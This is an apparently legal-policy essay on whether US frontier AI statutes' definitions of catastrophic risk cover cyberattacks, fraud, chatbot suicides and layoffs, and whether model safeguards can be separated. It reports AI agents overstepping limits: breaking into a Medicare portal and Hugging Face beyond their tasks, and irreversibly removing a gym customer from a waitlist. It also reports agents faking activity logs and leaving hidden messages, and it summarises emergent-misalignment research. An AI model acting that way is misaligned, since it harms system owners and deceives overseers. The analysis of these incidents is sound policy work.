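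Anthropic's 2026 report describes a case that comes closer to a single large incident. A suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for large data thefts, broke into one software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work. If the losses are counted together because there was only one break-in, an average of just over $5 million per customer would bring the total above $1 billion. The loss would be hard to price, though, because a company still has its data after someone copies it. In most of the operations the report describes, people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents brought back, which would again count as oversight.

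Ordinary law covers both cases without these difficulties. Extortion is a crime everywhere in the United States, and state statutes and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibit breaking into a computer. Breach notification laws may also require organizations that lose health or financial records to tell the people affected. A prosecutor doesn't need to prove that the losses reached $1 billion, or how much computing power went into training the model.

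### An agent in the Medicare portal

The incident at Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, was nearly the reverse of the extortion case. Early on June 19, 2026, an agent inside OpenAI was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents the government tabled in parliament. The agent tried to get non-public data from a national health statistics agency and failed. It then broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

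OpenAI later told the Australian government that the agent had read parts of the server's program files and settings and had created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or passwords. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

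The conduct in this case fits the American definition well, but the harm doesn't fit at all. No human was directing the break-in, and the agent had arguably evaded its developer's control, since it was asked to research medical spending, not to break into a government server. It is less clear whether the agent committed a "cyberattack", because neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act defines the word and the agent was apparently looking for statistics. As for the harm, nobody died, and no one has suggested a loss anywhere near $1 billion.

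But the definition concerns risk, and the breach is evidence of risk. An agent that breaks into a government server to finish a research task might do the same to a hospital system that people's lives depend on. So a regulator could reasonably take the incident seriously, even though the damage was trivial.

Ordinary law fits this case badly. Sparke Helmore, an Australian law firm, examined similar incidents before the Medicare breach became public. Under Australia's Criminal Code, a prosecutor must prove that a person intended the unauthorized access, which is difficult if a model acted on its own. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also requires intent. Australia's privacy law requires people to be notified of data breaches only when personal information is involved, and the agent apparently saw none.

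The requirement of "no meaningful human oversight" has a better justification than the extortion case suggests. Prosecutors can charge a criminal who directs a model, but when a model acts alone, there may be nobody with a guilty mind, so a law that regulates the developer's safeguards adds more to what criminal law already covers. This difference between frontier safety law and criminal law doesn't depend on the size of the harm.

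### Mythos, Fable 5 and export controls

Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, and the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws alarmed officials in Washington, though no attack had taken place. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026), the White House had until then mostly dismissed such risks and tried to preempt state AI safety laws. It then issued an executive order calling for a voluntary program, led by the National Security Agency, to test the offensive cyber abilities of frontier models before release.

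On June 12 the government went much further, using its power over exports to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public entirely.

There were no victims, so the risk itself was the only part of the definition that could apply. Under SB 53, the risk that Fable 5 might carry out a huge cyberattack on its own would count, but the risk that a foreign hacker might direct it in such an attack usually would not. GAAIA's weapons provision didn't cover cyber weapons either, although Representative Trahan wrote that Mythos's cyber capabilities had moved her to support the bill.

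In June, officials could restrict Fable 5 without finding that it threatened more than 50 people or $1 billion in property, because export control law concerns who may receive a technology. Bullock doesn't say whether the decision was wise, which he thinks depends on how serious the vulnerability behind it was. He objects that officials had to improvise with powers not designed for frontier AI, some of them legally doubtful, and that Anthropic got no due process. He wants Congress to write a proper framework.

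His argument supports a federal law on catastrophic cyber risk, and a state could hardly take the federal government's place here, since states don't run export controls or the National Security Agency. But criminals were using different models from the ones that worried federal officials. Anthropic reviewed misuse from December 2025 to August 2026 and found that attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic has an interest in that finding and can only report the misuse it detects. Still, a federal law aimed at the newest models' cyber capabilities would have left most of these cases to ordinary criminal law, and no frontier statute applies when a criminal uses a model below the computing threshold.

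Developers make similar judgments about capability before any law requires them to. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its upcoming Astra model had reached the company's critical threshold for carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks autonomously. OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls (Fortune, 2026).

### A fraud worth $1.2 billion

If a gang used an AI agent to defraud 600,000 people of $2,000 each, the losses would total $1.2 billion. Theft by false pretense is on the statutory list, but whether the fraud counts as a catastrophe depends on what a "single incident" is and how closely the gang supervised the agent.

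If each deception is a separate incident, each causes only $2,000 of harm, far below the $1 billion threshold. The words "theft by false pretense" would then never cover fraud on ordinary people, only the rare swindle that takes more than $1 billion from one victim or a few victims at once. If the whole campaign is one incident, the words could also cover fraud that takes small sums from many people, which is a more plausible use. Criminal law partly supports both readings. The federal wire fraud statute punishes a "scheme" to defraud, but prosecutors can charge each electronic transmission that furthers the scheme as a separate crime.

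Treating the campaign as one incident makes most sense when one gang runs one agent according to one plan, and less sense when the thefts have less in common. If 40 unrelated gangs had used the same model and each had stolen an equal share, $30 million from 15,000 people, only the model would connect the thefts. A regulator might still add them together under GAAIA, which doesn't require a single incident.

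The fraud's classification could also change over time. If the gang worked at a steady pace for a year, it would defraud about 1,640 people a day, and the losses would not pass $1 billion until day 305. A state attorney general would be pursuing an ordinary fraud for ten months and a catastrophic one in the eleventh, although the gang, the model and the method had not changed. The fraud could become ordinary again if banks recovered $250 million for the victims, leaving a loss of $950 million, because the statutes don't specify whether to count losses before or after refunds.

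Human supervision is also hard to judge at this scale. Someone who spent one minute checking each of the 600,000 frauds would need 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work, so nobody would be seriously supervising most of the individual thefts. But the gang's leader could still choose whom to target, watch the money arrive and change the plan when it stopped working. If that counts as meaningful supervision, the fraud falls outside the state definitions and the FRONTIER Act, no matter how much the gang steals. If the leader instead started the agent and left it to run unattended, the same fraud might be covered.

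If the gang had tricked the model into ignoring its safeguards, a prosecutor might argue that the fraud counts because the model evaded its developer's control. That would be a stretch, since the gang evaded the developer's control and the model then did what the gang wanted.

Fraud is a crime at any size, so the gang can go to prison however its fraud is classified. The classification affects what a government may require of the developer. A state might want developers to detect and block scams that cost its residents $2,000 each. As with pathogens, the same safeguard would also help prevent the catastrophic case, the $1.2 billion fraud.

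### Small breaches as safety incidents

California lawmakers deliberately excluded harmless losses of control from the state's reporting rule. A legislative analysis records an amendment that limited some categories of critical safety incident to events that result in harm.

The limit mattered within months of the law taking effect. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. OpenAI believes they were looking for answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions, and Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents took part.

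Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the California office that receives incident reports, told legislators in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". His office added that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

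Snow's conclusion is open to some doubt. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Mission Local reports that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. In the text AGORA reproduces, the law exempts deception only during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", although KQED describes safety evaluations as excluded from the law. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so a lawyer could argue that faking logs was a different behavior and the exception didn't apply.

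This argument would not arise under the FRONTIER Act, which would give developers 72 hours to report any loss of control. If the Act had been in force and the Medicare breach counted as a loss of control, OpenAI would have had to report it by mid-August, since its security team had documented the incident by August 12. OpenAI notified the Australian agency on September 10, by emailing an address for public tips. Staff saw the message about 36 hours later.

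A rule with no harm threshold also covers very small events. Suppose an agent escapes from a test, breaks into a small company's computer and reads one customer's address and bank details. The company might have to notify the customer under a state breach notification law, and the developer would have to report the same breach to the Commerce Department as a critical safety incident under the FRONTIER Act.

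The two reports would contain different information, because the hacked company knows what the intruder saw and the developer knows how its model escaped. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its systems days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test, but in the Medicare case the agency learned of the intrusion from OpenAI. Breach notification also informs the people whose data leaked, while developers' incident reports go confidentially to officials.

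The FRONTIER Act doesn't define "loss of control", so it is unclear how small an event could qualify. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, discussed a news report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant booked classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. If the assistant ran on a frontier model, a developer who read the Act very literally might feel obliged to report the incident to the Commerce Department.

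Regulators have good reason to accept some trivial reports. A model escape that harms nobody may reveal the same weakness as one that later harms thousands, and regulators learn little if they hear only about disasters. But a reporting rule this broad would be a very bad way to set the limits of state power. If the federal government had exclusive authority over every critical safety incident, a state could lose its authority over a privacy breach affecting one person because the intruder was a frontier model.

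### Two governments and one event

Overlap of this kind is common in American law, and it usually works. Someone who robs a bank can break both state and federal law, and both governments can prosecute. Nobody had to decide whether the attack on Hugging Face was a catastrophic risk or an ordinary computer crime before authorities could respond. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation even though SB 53 had not required a report, and OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities.

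The frontier statutes already contain ways to manage the overlap. California's emergency services office may let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state's, even if that rule doesn't require them to send California a report. Illinois has a similar provision but will accept a federal rule only if it also requires independent audits.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general sue developers for breaking its reporting rules and sign up to receive incident reports. They would normally have to notify the U.S. Attorney General before suing. If the U.S. Attorney General then sued over the same violations, the state's case would pause until the federal one ended. These provisions would let several governments act on one event without holding competing trials.

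Concurrent jurisdiction works well for reports and penalties, because a company can file two reports or face two lawsuits without contradiction. It works less well for safeguards, which can conflict. A developer that offers one model nationwide might face a federal order to let vetted security researchers use the model's ability to find security flaws and a state order to block that ability for everyone. Concurrent jurisdiction can't resolve that conflict, so one government's rule has to prevail.

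Congress could therefore give the federal government exclusive authority over safeguards against catastrophic cyber risk while leaving both federal and state governments free to respond to the same attack. It would have to define that authority by the duties placed on developers, and expressly preserve state computer-crime, fraud and breach notification laws even when a frontier model is involved. If Congress instead defined it as covering "catastrophic cyber incidents", defendants in every large hacking case could argue that the state had no authority to prosecute them.

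## Consumer, child-safety and labor harms outside the statutory definition

The statutory definition of catastrophic risk can cover a large enough fraud or cyberattack, but not a teenager's suicide after months of talking to a chatbot or the loss of a job, even if the same thing happens to a million people. These excluded harms come from the same companies as the catastrophic ones, and often from the same models. They are also the AI harms that most people might experience themselves.

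### Suicides and a flattering update

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT guided him to take his own life, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, had already sued Character.AI, a company whose users talk with invented characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 the federal judge in her case let most of the claims proceed and treated the app as a product for her claims about its design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was at fault. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed the Raines' in November 2025, four of them over suicides.

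The families relied on ordinary state law about defective products and negligence, which didn't require them to prove anything about computing power or show that 50 other people were harmed. Besides money, the Raines asked the court to make OpenAI verify users' ages, end conversations automatically when someone discusses methods of self-harm, and submit to regular audits by an independent monitor. A federal safety regulator might order similar measures, including the audits, so a private lawsuit can do some of a regulator's work, as the punitive damages in the Silkwood case did.

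A single change to a model can also affect nearly all of a chatbot's users at once. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and the new version flattered users. OpenAI later said it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. The company began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. In a review that May, it traced the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. The company went ahead because its formal tests and its trials with users looked good, but none of the formal tests measured flattery.

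The number of vulnerable people who use a chatbot is easier to estimate than the number it harms. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.15 percent of active users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI gave no headcount, but ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the Australian Psychological Society put the first group at 1.2 million people and the second at 560,000. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

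OpenAI warns that these rough figures may change materially, and that a system tuned to catch rare conversations will also flag some harmless ones. They are also not evidence that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. About one in 20 American adults seriously considers suicide each year, so any service this large will have many users in danger, and it may well help some of them. But when 1.2 million such people use it each week, even a small rate of bad answers affects a lot of people.

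The company has reduced that rate. In September 2025 it was starting to send some conversations that showed signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which apply its safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). By late October OpenAI estimated that responses about suicide and self-harm fell short of its standards 65 percent less often than before. On a deliberately difficult test of more than 1,000 such conversations, the updated model met the standards 91 percent of the time, up from 77 percent. The definition of a good answer is somewhat unclear, since the clinicians who graded responses agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

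### Many deaths and no single incident

Suppose a chatbot's bad answers contributed to the death of one in every 20,000 of those 1.2 million people. That would be 60 deaths, more than the statutory threshold of 50. But the deaths would happen on different days, after different conversations, to people with different troubles, so it would be very odd to call them one incident.

The U.S. House of Representatives' July text of the FRONTIER Act refers to "a single incident involving a frontier model doing any of the following", and the state laws use the same phrase. The incident must therefore be something the model does. This counts against treating a company's release of a flawed model as the incident, though a lawyer might try that argument with the April 2025 update, because one company made one decision on one date.

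Even if a court accepted the release as the incident, the deaths would have to occur by one of the three listed routes. Nobody in these cases built a weapon. The second route's list of crimes includes murder but not manslaughter, and states mostly treat encouraging a suicide as a separate crime or, at worst, as manslaughter. In 2017, for example, a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter for urging her boyfriend, by text and phone, to go through with his suicide.

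The remaining route covers models that evade the control of their developer or user. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice late in a long conversation has failed to do what its developer trained it to do. But if every such failure counted as evading control, almost any mistake by a model would qualify and the list would exclude very little, so a court would probably require something closer to an escape.

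GAAIA has no single-incident requirement, so a regulator could add the 60 deaths together, but they would still fall outside the definition because the draft keeps a list of routes to harm, and suicide after a conversation isn't on it. The regulator would also have to show that the deaths were "a result of" what the model did, which is hard when many of the people were in danger before they opened the chatbot. Congress could add a route for encouraging self-harm or delete the list, but deleting it would also bring in hospital dosing errors and every other ordinary accident that a frontier model might contribute to.

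The computing threshold is a further obstacle. OpenAI has not published how much computing power it used to train GPT-4o, the model in the Raine case, so outsiders can't be sure that it was a frontier model. This kind of harm also doesn't require an especially capable model. A lonely teenager can become attached to a fairly weak chatbot, whereas correcting someone's mistakes in making a pathogen probably takes a stronger one.

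Lawmakers have written separate laws for chatbots, and these look quite different from the frontier statutes. California's SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027 they must also tell the state each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. An annual count suits a harm that builds up one person at a time, just as a 72-hour report suits a stolen model. In Congress, the Future of Privacy Forum counts five major chatbot proposals, including the GUARD Act and the SAFE BOTs Act. (Whether a federal frontier law would displace the state versions depends on how Congress draws the boundary. The July FRONTIER Act would preserve laws protecting minors.)

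Some campaigners who care about both subjects also separate them. In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and others wrote to the Senate calling for binding standards and independent audits for the most advanced models (ARI, 2026). They said child chatbot safety also deserves attention, but they did not include it in the "necessary foundation" for governing frontier risks.

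A decent reason to treat these harms differently from catastrophic ones is that companies can observe bad conversations, change the model and check whether the rate falls, and courts can hear from the families afterward. Learning from harm in this way would be too dangerous with pathogens, and a company that contributed to a disaster might not have enough money to pay for the damage. Though it was not a catastrophe, the flattering update would still interest a regulator of catastrophic risk. A training change had an effect that the company didn't intend, the formal tests missed it, and the company released the model despite its testers' doubts. The same failures could happen again with a more dangerous behavior.

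The separation also has a political drawback. Bullock points out that laws protecting children from AI have powerful supporters. He thinks it makes no political sense to displace those laws in return for a bill with strong frontier-safety provisions but nothing for children.

### Job loss and the labor proposals of 2026

Suppose a company replaces 20,000 workers, each earning $60,000 a year, with a frontier model on a single day. They would lose $1.2 billion in wages in the first year. That loss is above $1 billion, and because one decision caused it, it looks more like a single incident than the suicides do.

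The layoff would still fall outside the definition, because nobody has died or been injured, and future wages from a job that an employer may end at any time are not usually property. (The U.S. Supreme Court has treated some secure public jobs as property, but when deciding whether a government must offer a hearing before dismissing someone.) The layoff also doesn't follow any of the listed routes, since an employer who lawfully dismisses people hasn't stolen anything and the model has done what its user wanted.

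The sponsors of GAAIA nonetheless put frontier safety and jobs in the same draft. In the announcement, Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), Representative Trahan spoke of threats to "our national security, our safety, and our workforce." But the draft deals with jobs in a separate title, which consists largely of information-gathering and training. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the Labor Department would choose at least 15 AI-sensitive occupations and publish employment forecasts for them two, four and eight years ahead. It would also study a program to help workers displaced by AI, modeled on existing help for people who lose their jobs to foreign trade.

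The title's main duty for employers concerns layoff notices. Federal law already requires many employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. Under GAAIA, if AI was a "substantial factor" in the layoff, the notice would also have to describe the AI, estimate the percentage of job losses attributable to it and list any retraining the employer had offered. None of this reappeared in the FRONTIER Act that July. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes nine sections, which cover transparency, audits, emergency orders and similar matters.

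States have pursued similar ideas. Connecticut enacted SB 5, which requires employers to tell the state's Labor Department whether a mass layoff is related to their use of AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Djuric (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence legislative efforts increase across the US*, describes three bills that California legislators introduced in February 2026:

- SB 951 would require 60 days' notice before an employer displaces 50 or more workers within 30 days, with a specific notice if AI was the whole cause.
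- SB 947 would stop employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone.
- AB 1883 would forbid them to use facial recognition to draw inferences about workers for employment decisions.

In May Governor Newsom also ordered state agencies to prepare for economic disruption from AI.

These measures differ in how large a role AI must play in a layoff before they apply. Suppose a call center cuts 500 jobs, 300 because a model now answers the phone and 200 because fewer people are calling. In Connecticut, the employer would report that the layoff was related to AI. Under GAAIA, it would probably have to disclose AI as a substantial factor and attribute 60 percent of the cuts to it. Under SB 951, as Djuric describes it, the employer could argue that the specific notice didn't apply because AI was not the whole cause. None of these measures would require the employer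 to keep anyone on the payroll.

### A hypothetical ban on replacing workers

A state could go much further and bar employers from replacing workers with frontier models. ARI's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) considers a similar rule, which would prevent employers from using AI in employment at all, and calls it "a blunt, unlikely intervention". Such a rule is still a useful test case because its aim would be plainly economic and its effect on frontier AI might be large.

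If the state accounts for a tenth of a developer's revenue, and half of that comes from employers who are replacing staff, the ban would cost the developer 5 percent of its revenue. If states accounting for half its revenue passed the same law, it would lose 25 percent. A loss that large could delay its next frontier model. California's economic moratorium stopped new reactors in a similarly indirect way, without any rule about how to build them.

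None of the three main frontier bills before Congress in early December 2026 would preempt stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Suppose, though, that Congress had reserved catastrophic-risk safety to the federal government, as it did nuclear safety. A developer would then argue, with some reason, that the ban affected its safety decisions. With less revenue, it might hire fewer safety researchers, or it might release its next model later and test it for longer. But a higher minimum wage also leaves a nuclear plant with less money for safety, and the Supreme Court thought such effects too remote for preemption. The ban wouldn't require the developer to change any safeguards, so it would probably survive.

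Small changes to the ban could alter that answer. If the state exempted models that can't act without a person's approval, developers would have good reason to build an approval step into the models they sell. Human oversight is one element of catastrophic risk, so the state would be influencing a safety decision fairly directly. Even without that exemption, the ban might lead developers to train models just below the computing threshold, where neither the ban nor the frontier safety rules would apply. A law that covered every kind of automation would avoid both problems, but it would be far more disruptive.

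### Catastrophe from accumulated harms

Two academic works published in 2025 challenge the separation drawn so far between catastrophe and harms such as layoffs and loneliness among teenagers. Both concern existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. Decisive risk is the risk that a very powerful AI system causes an abrupt disaster. Accumulative risk comes from many smaller harms that weaken a society until it can't recover from a shock it would once have survived. In her main scenario, manipulation, insecure computer systems, surveillance, economic instability and violations of rights get worse together over the years. A cyberattack on power grids then sets off a collapse because these harms have left people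 too poor, divided and distrustful to cope with it.

Whether an incident meets the statutory definition depends partly on the society in which it happens, because that affects how much harm it does. The same attack on the same hospital might kill 20 people when the hospital has spare staff and working backups, and 70 when it has neither. A model could therefore come to pose a catastrophic risk without anyone changing it. Ordinary state laws on hospitals, utilities and fraud affect how many people die, though they are not considered frontier safety laws.

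Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues go further in *Gradual Disempowerment*, since their account doesn't require a shock. They observe that governments, businesses and cultures serve people's interests partly because they depend on people. Employers need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has more reason to keep them educated and reasonably content than one funded by oil. If AI did most of the work and produced most of the tax revenue, governments would have less reason to care what citizens wanted.

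The effects could then reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people would have more money to influence politics, and politicians who depended on those companies would be slower to restrict them. Each step might be lawful and even sensible for whoever took it, since a company that refused to automate would lose business to one that did. Eventually, people might be unable to regain their influence.

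None of the three listed routes covers people's loss of collective control over the economy and the state, which could happen even if every model remained under the control of its developer and user.

The argument also changes how a judge might see the hypothetical employment ban. Suppose the legislature finds that the ban protects wages. Under the nuclear precedents, that is a permissible economic purpose. Now suppose the legislature instead cites Kulveit and colleagues and finds that the ban prevents humanity from losing control of its future. The employers' duties are identical, but the state has announced a safety purpose, much as the backers of California's Proposition 15 did for reactors. If the federal field included every kind of existential risk, the second version would be at serious risk of preemption.

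Kasirzadeh uses a scenario to show how a collapse could happen but does not estimate its probability. Kulveit and colleagues reason from history and incentives, and no one has yet observed the whole process they describe. People might use obedient AI systems to protect their own influence. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because obedient systems working for competing companies and governments can still push everyone toward a result that few of them want. That seems right but incomplete, because laws and elections have restrained destructive competition before. The disagreement is largely over whether they would still do so once employers and governments needed people less.

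### Why a broader definition would not help

Even if Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues are right, defining catastrophic risk broadly enough to include job loss, manipulation and the decay of institutions would be a very poor way for Congress to divide federal from state power. A definition that covers all social harm sets no boundary between the two. Wages, schools, elections, taxes and policing all affect how much influence people have and how well a society copes with a shock. If Congress reserved the whole subject to the federal government, a developer could challenge almost any state law that touched AI.

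Counting unemployment as a catastrophic risk would also change the safety regulator's job. The Secretary of Commerce could use the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers to suspend a model because it put accountants out of work. Independent assessors would have to weigh a model's benefits against its effect on wages, which is a matter for elected politicians and has little to do with whether a model can escape.

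People who worry most about accumulated harms have a reason to prefer a narrow statutory definition wherever the scope of federal preemption depends on it. A narrow definition leaves states free to act on fraud, child safety and jobs, and on this view those laws keep a society resilient.

A narrow definition could still lead to neglect of the harms it excludes, because officials whose job is to prevent single incidents will tend to look for those. No state can do much about the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and one that banned the replacement of workers might lose employers to its neighbors. Without calling unemployment a catastrophic risk, Congress could set minimum national labor standards, let states exceed them, and fund the kind of employment forecasts that GAAIA proposed.

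## Whether safeguards can be separated inside a model

Leaving consumer protection to the states assumes that a developer can follow a state's rules without affecting its own safeguards against catastrophe. A state might require chatbots to stop flattering users in distress, for example. If a developer can comply without changing how its model responds to questions about pathogens, the law regulates only a consumer harm. But if complying changes the model's behavior everywhere, the law in effect regulates catastrophic-risk safety too, even if the legislature didn't intend it to. The nuclear test is whether a state law has a direct and substantial effect on safety decisions. For AI, that depends partly on whether developers can change one behavior of a model without changing others.

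### The model and the product around it

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous collection of text. Most of the model's knowledge comes from this stage. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, developers score the model's own attempts and adjust the weights to make the better ones more likely. Every stage changes the same set of weights, and no separate part of it is reserved for complying with consumer law.

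A chatbot has several layers around the model. Instructions, normally hidden from users, tell the model how to behave in that product. Filters, which are often smaller models, check what people type and what the model writes back. Account settings determine who can use which features, so a company can treat a 14-year-old differently from a hospital pharmacist. The company can change any of these layers without retraining the model.

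If a state required a crisis-line number in every conversation about suicide, an AI company could add a filter only for accounts there. Retraining the model would affect customers everywhere unless the company maintained a separate one. Companies do maintain some separate models. Anthropic, for example, has models for specialized uses that don't fully fit *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how it wants its general-access models to behave. But maintaining a different frontier model for each of several states would be much more expensive.

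Some safeguards against catastrophic risks can apparently also be switched off without disabling the rest of the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests deliberately run without cyber safeguards. Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. A filter on requests for hacking help wouldn't correct either tendency, so a developer would probably have to address them in training.

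### Keeping knowledge out of the training data

The best evidence for separation inside the weights comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would remain ignorant of dangerous biology if its developers removed the relevant text before training. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats, then flagged training documents containing two or more of those terms. The stricter version of their filter discarded every flagged document, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. A milder version sent flagged documents from the last phase of training to a second program, which separated worrying biology from ordinary biology and restored roughly half of them.

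The researchers then trained several models from scratch, using the same design and amount of text for each. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. The filtered models scored about as well as random guessing on one test of knowledge related to biological threats. The researchers observed no loss on tests of common sense, reading and 53 subjects outside biology. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing as training.

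The filtered models' scores on biological threats also didn't rise when O'Brien and colleagues trained them further on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add after pretraining, quickly became ineffective during the same training. It scrambles the model's processing of dangerous topics without removing the underlying knowledge.

That difference matters for preemption because the same state law could affect catastrophic-risk safety at one company and not at another. If a state consumer law led a developer to retrain its chatbot to be less flattering, the retraining probably wouldn't teach the model biology it had never learned. But it might weaken a safeguard like circuit breaking, and the developer would then have to retest the model's protection against biological weapons and perhaps repair it.

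The experiment has limits. The test questions were harmless stand-ins for weapons knowledge, and a much larger model might infer some of the missing facts from the biology that remained. The researchers also preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so the filter may have removed material that medical customers would find useful. They suggest a partial remedy for companies that keep their weights private. A filtered model can still use documents supplied to it, so the company could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive biology. Anthropic has described another approach, which confines dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses) to modules that a developer can switch on or off.

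Filtering training data suits hacking less well than biology, although O'Brien and colleagues tested only biology. A model can draft contracts and teach algebra without knowing much virology. But almost all writing about software discusses its flaws, and a model trained without that material would probably write worse code. Models also learn by practicing programming tasks, and filtering text can't remove what they learn that way. Removing the knowledge after training is difficult too. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models trained to forget cybersecurity facts. Most of the methods tested appeared to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

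Persuasion is even harder to filter out, because it isn't really a body of facts. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small share of documents, from propensities, such as a tendency to be abusive. They suspect that filtering works for knowledge but not for propensities. Two other projects found that models trained without toxic and harmful text were sometimes less resistant to misuse, perhaps because a model needs to have seen some bad behavior to avoid it. Persuasion seems to combine a propensity with ordinary skill in language. A model can learn it from advertisements, novels and sermons, and it has good uses, such as coaxing a child through algebra.

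### How bad training spreads

Training a model to behave badly in one subject can make it behave badly in others, which gives reason to doubt that developers can deal with each kind of harm separately. In a 2025 experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests and answers that contained insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to programming. For example, it proposed violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. Flawed code alone didn't seem to explain it, because the effect did not appear when Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code, or on insecure code that they presented as educational (*Re-Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

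Training on bad consumer advice can have the same effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers about health, law, personal finance and several other subjects. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the model. They found patterns of activity that resembled characters, the most influential of which they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Training on bad advice about brakes apparently made the model more likely to answer everything in the voice of someone who gives bad advice. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews other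 research, which suggests that training may produce broad misalignment more easily than a failure confined to one subject. At least for insecure code, about 200 benign examples were enough to fully suppress the misalignment.

The effect was less common in later experiments than the original one suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o, but training on insecure code caused it consistently in only 2 of the 12 open models they tested, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Most of the affected models had nearly mastered insecure code before they began to misbehave elsewhere. In five of seven cases, stopping training early avoided the problem while preserving at least 90 percent of what the model had learned about the task. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a separate study of open models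 in which Dickson found misalignment in well under 1 percent of answers.

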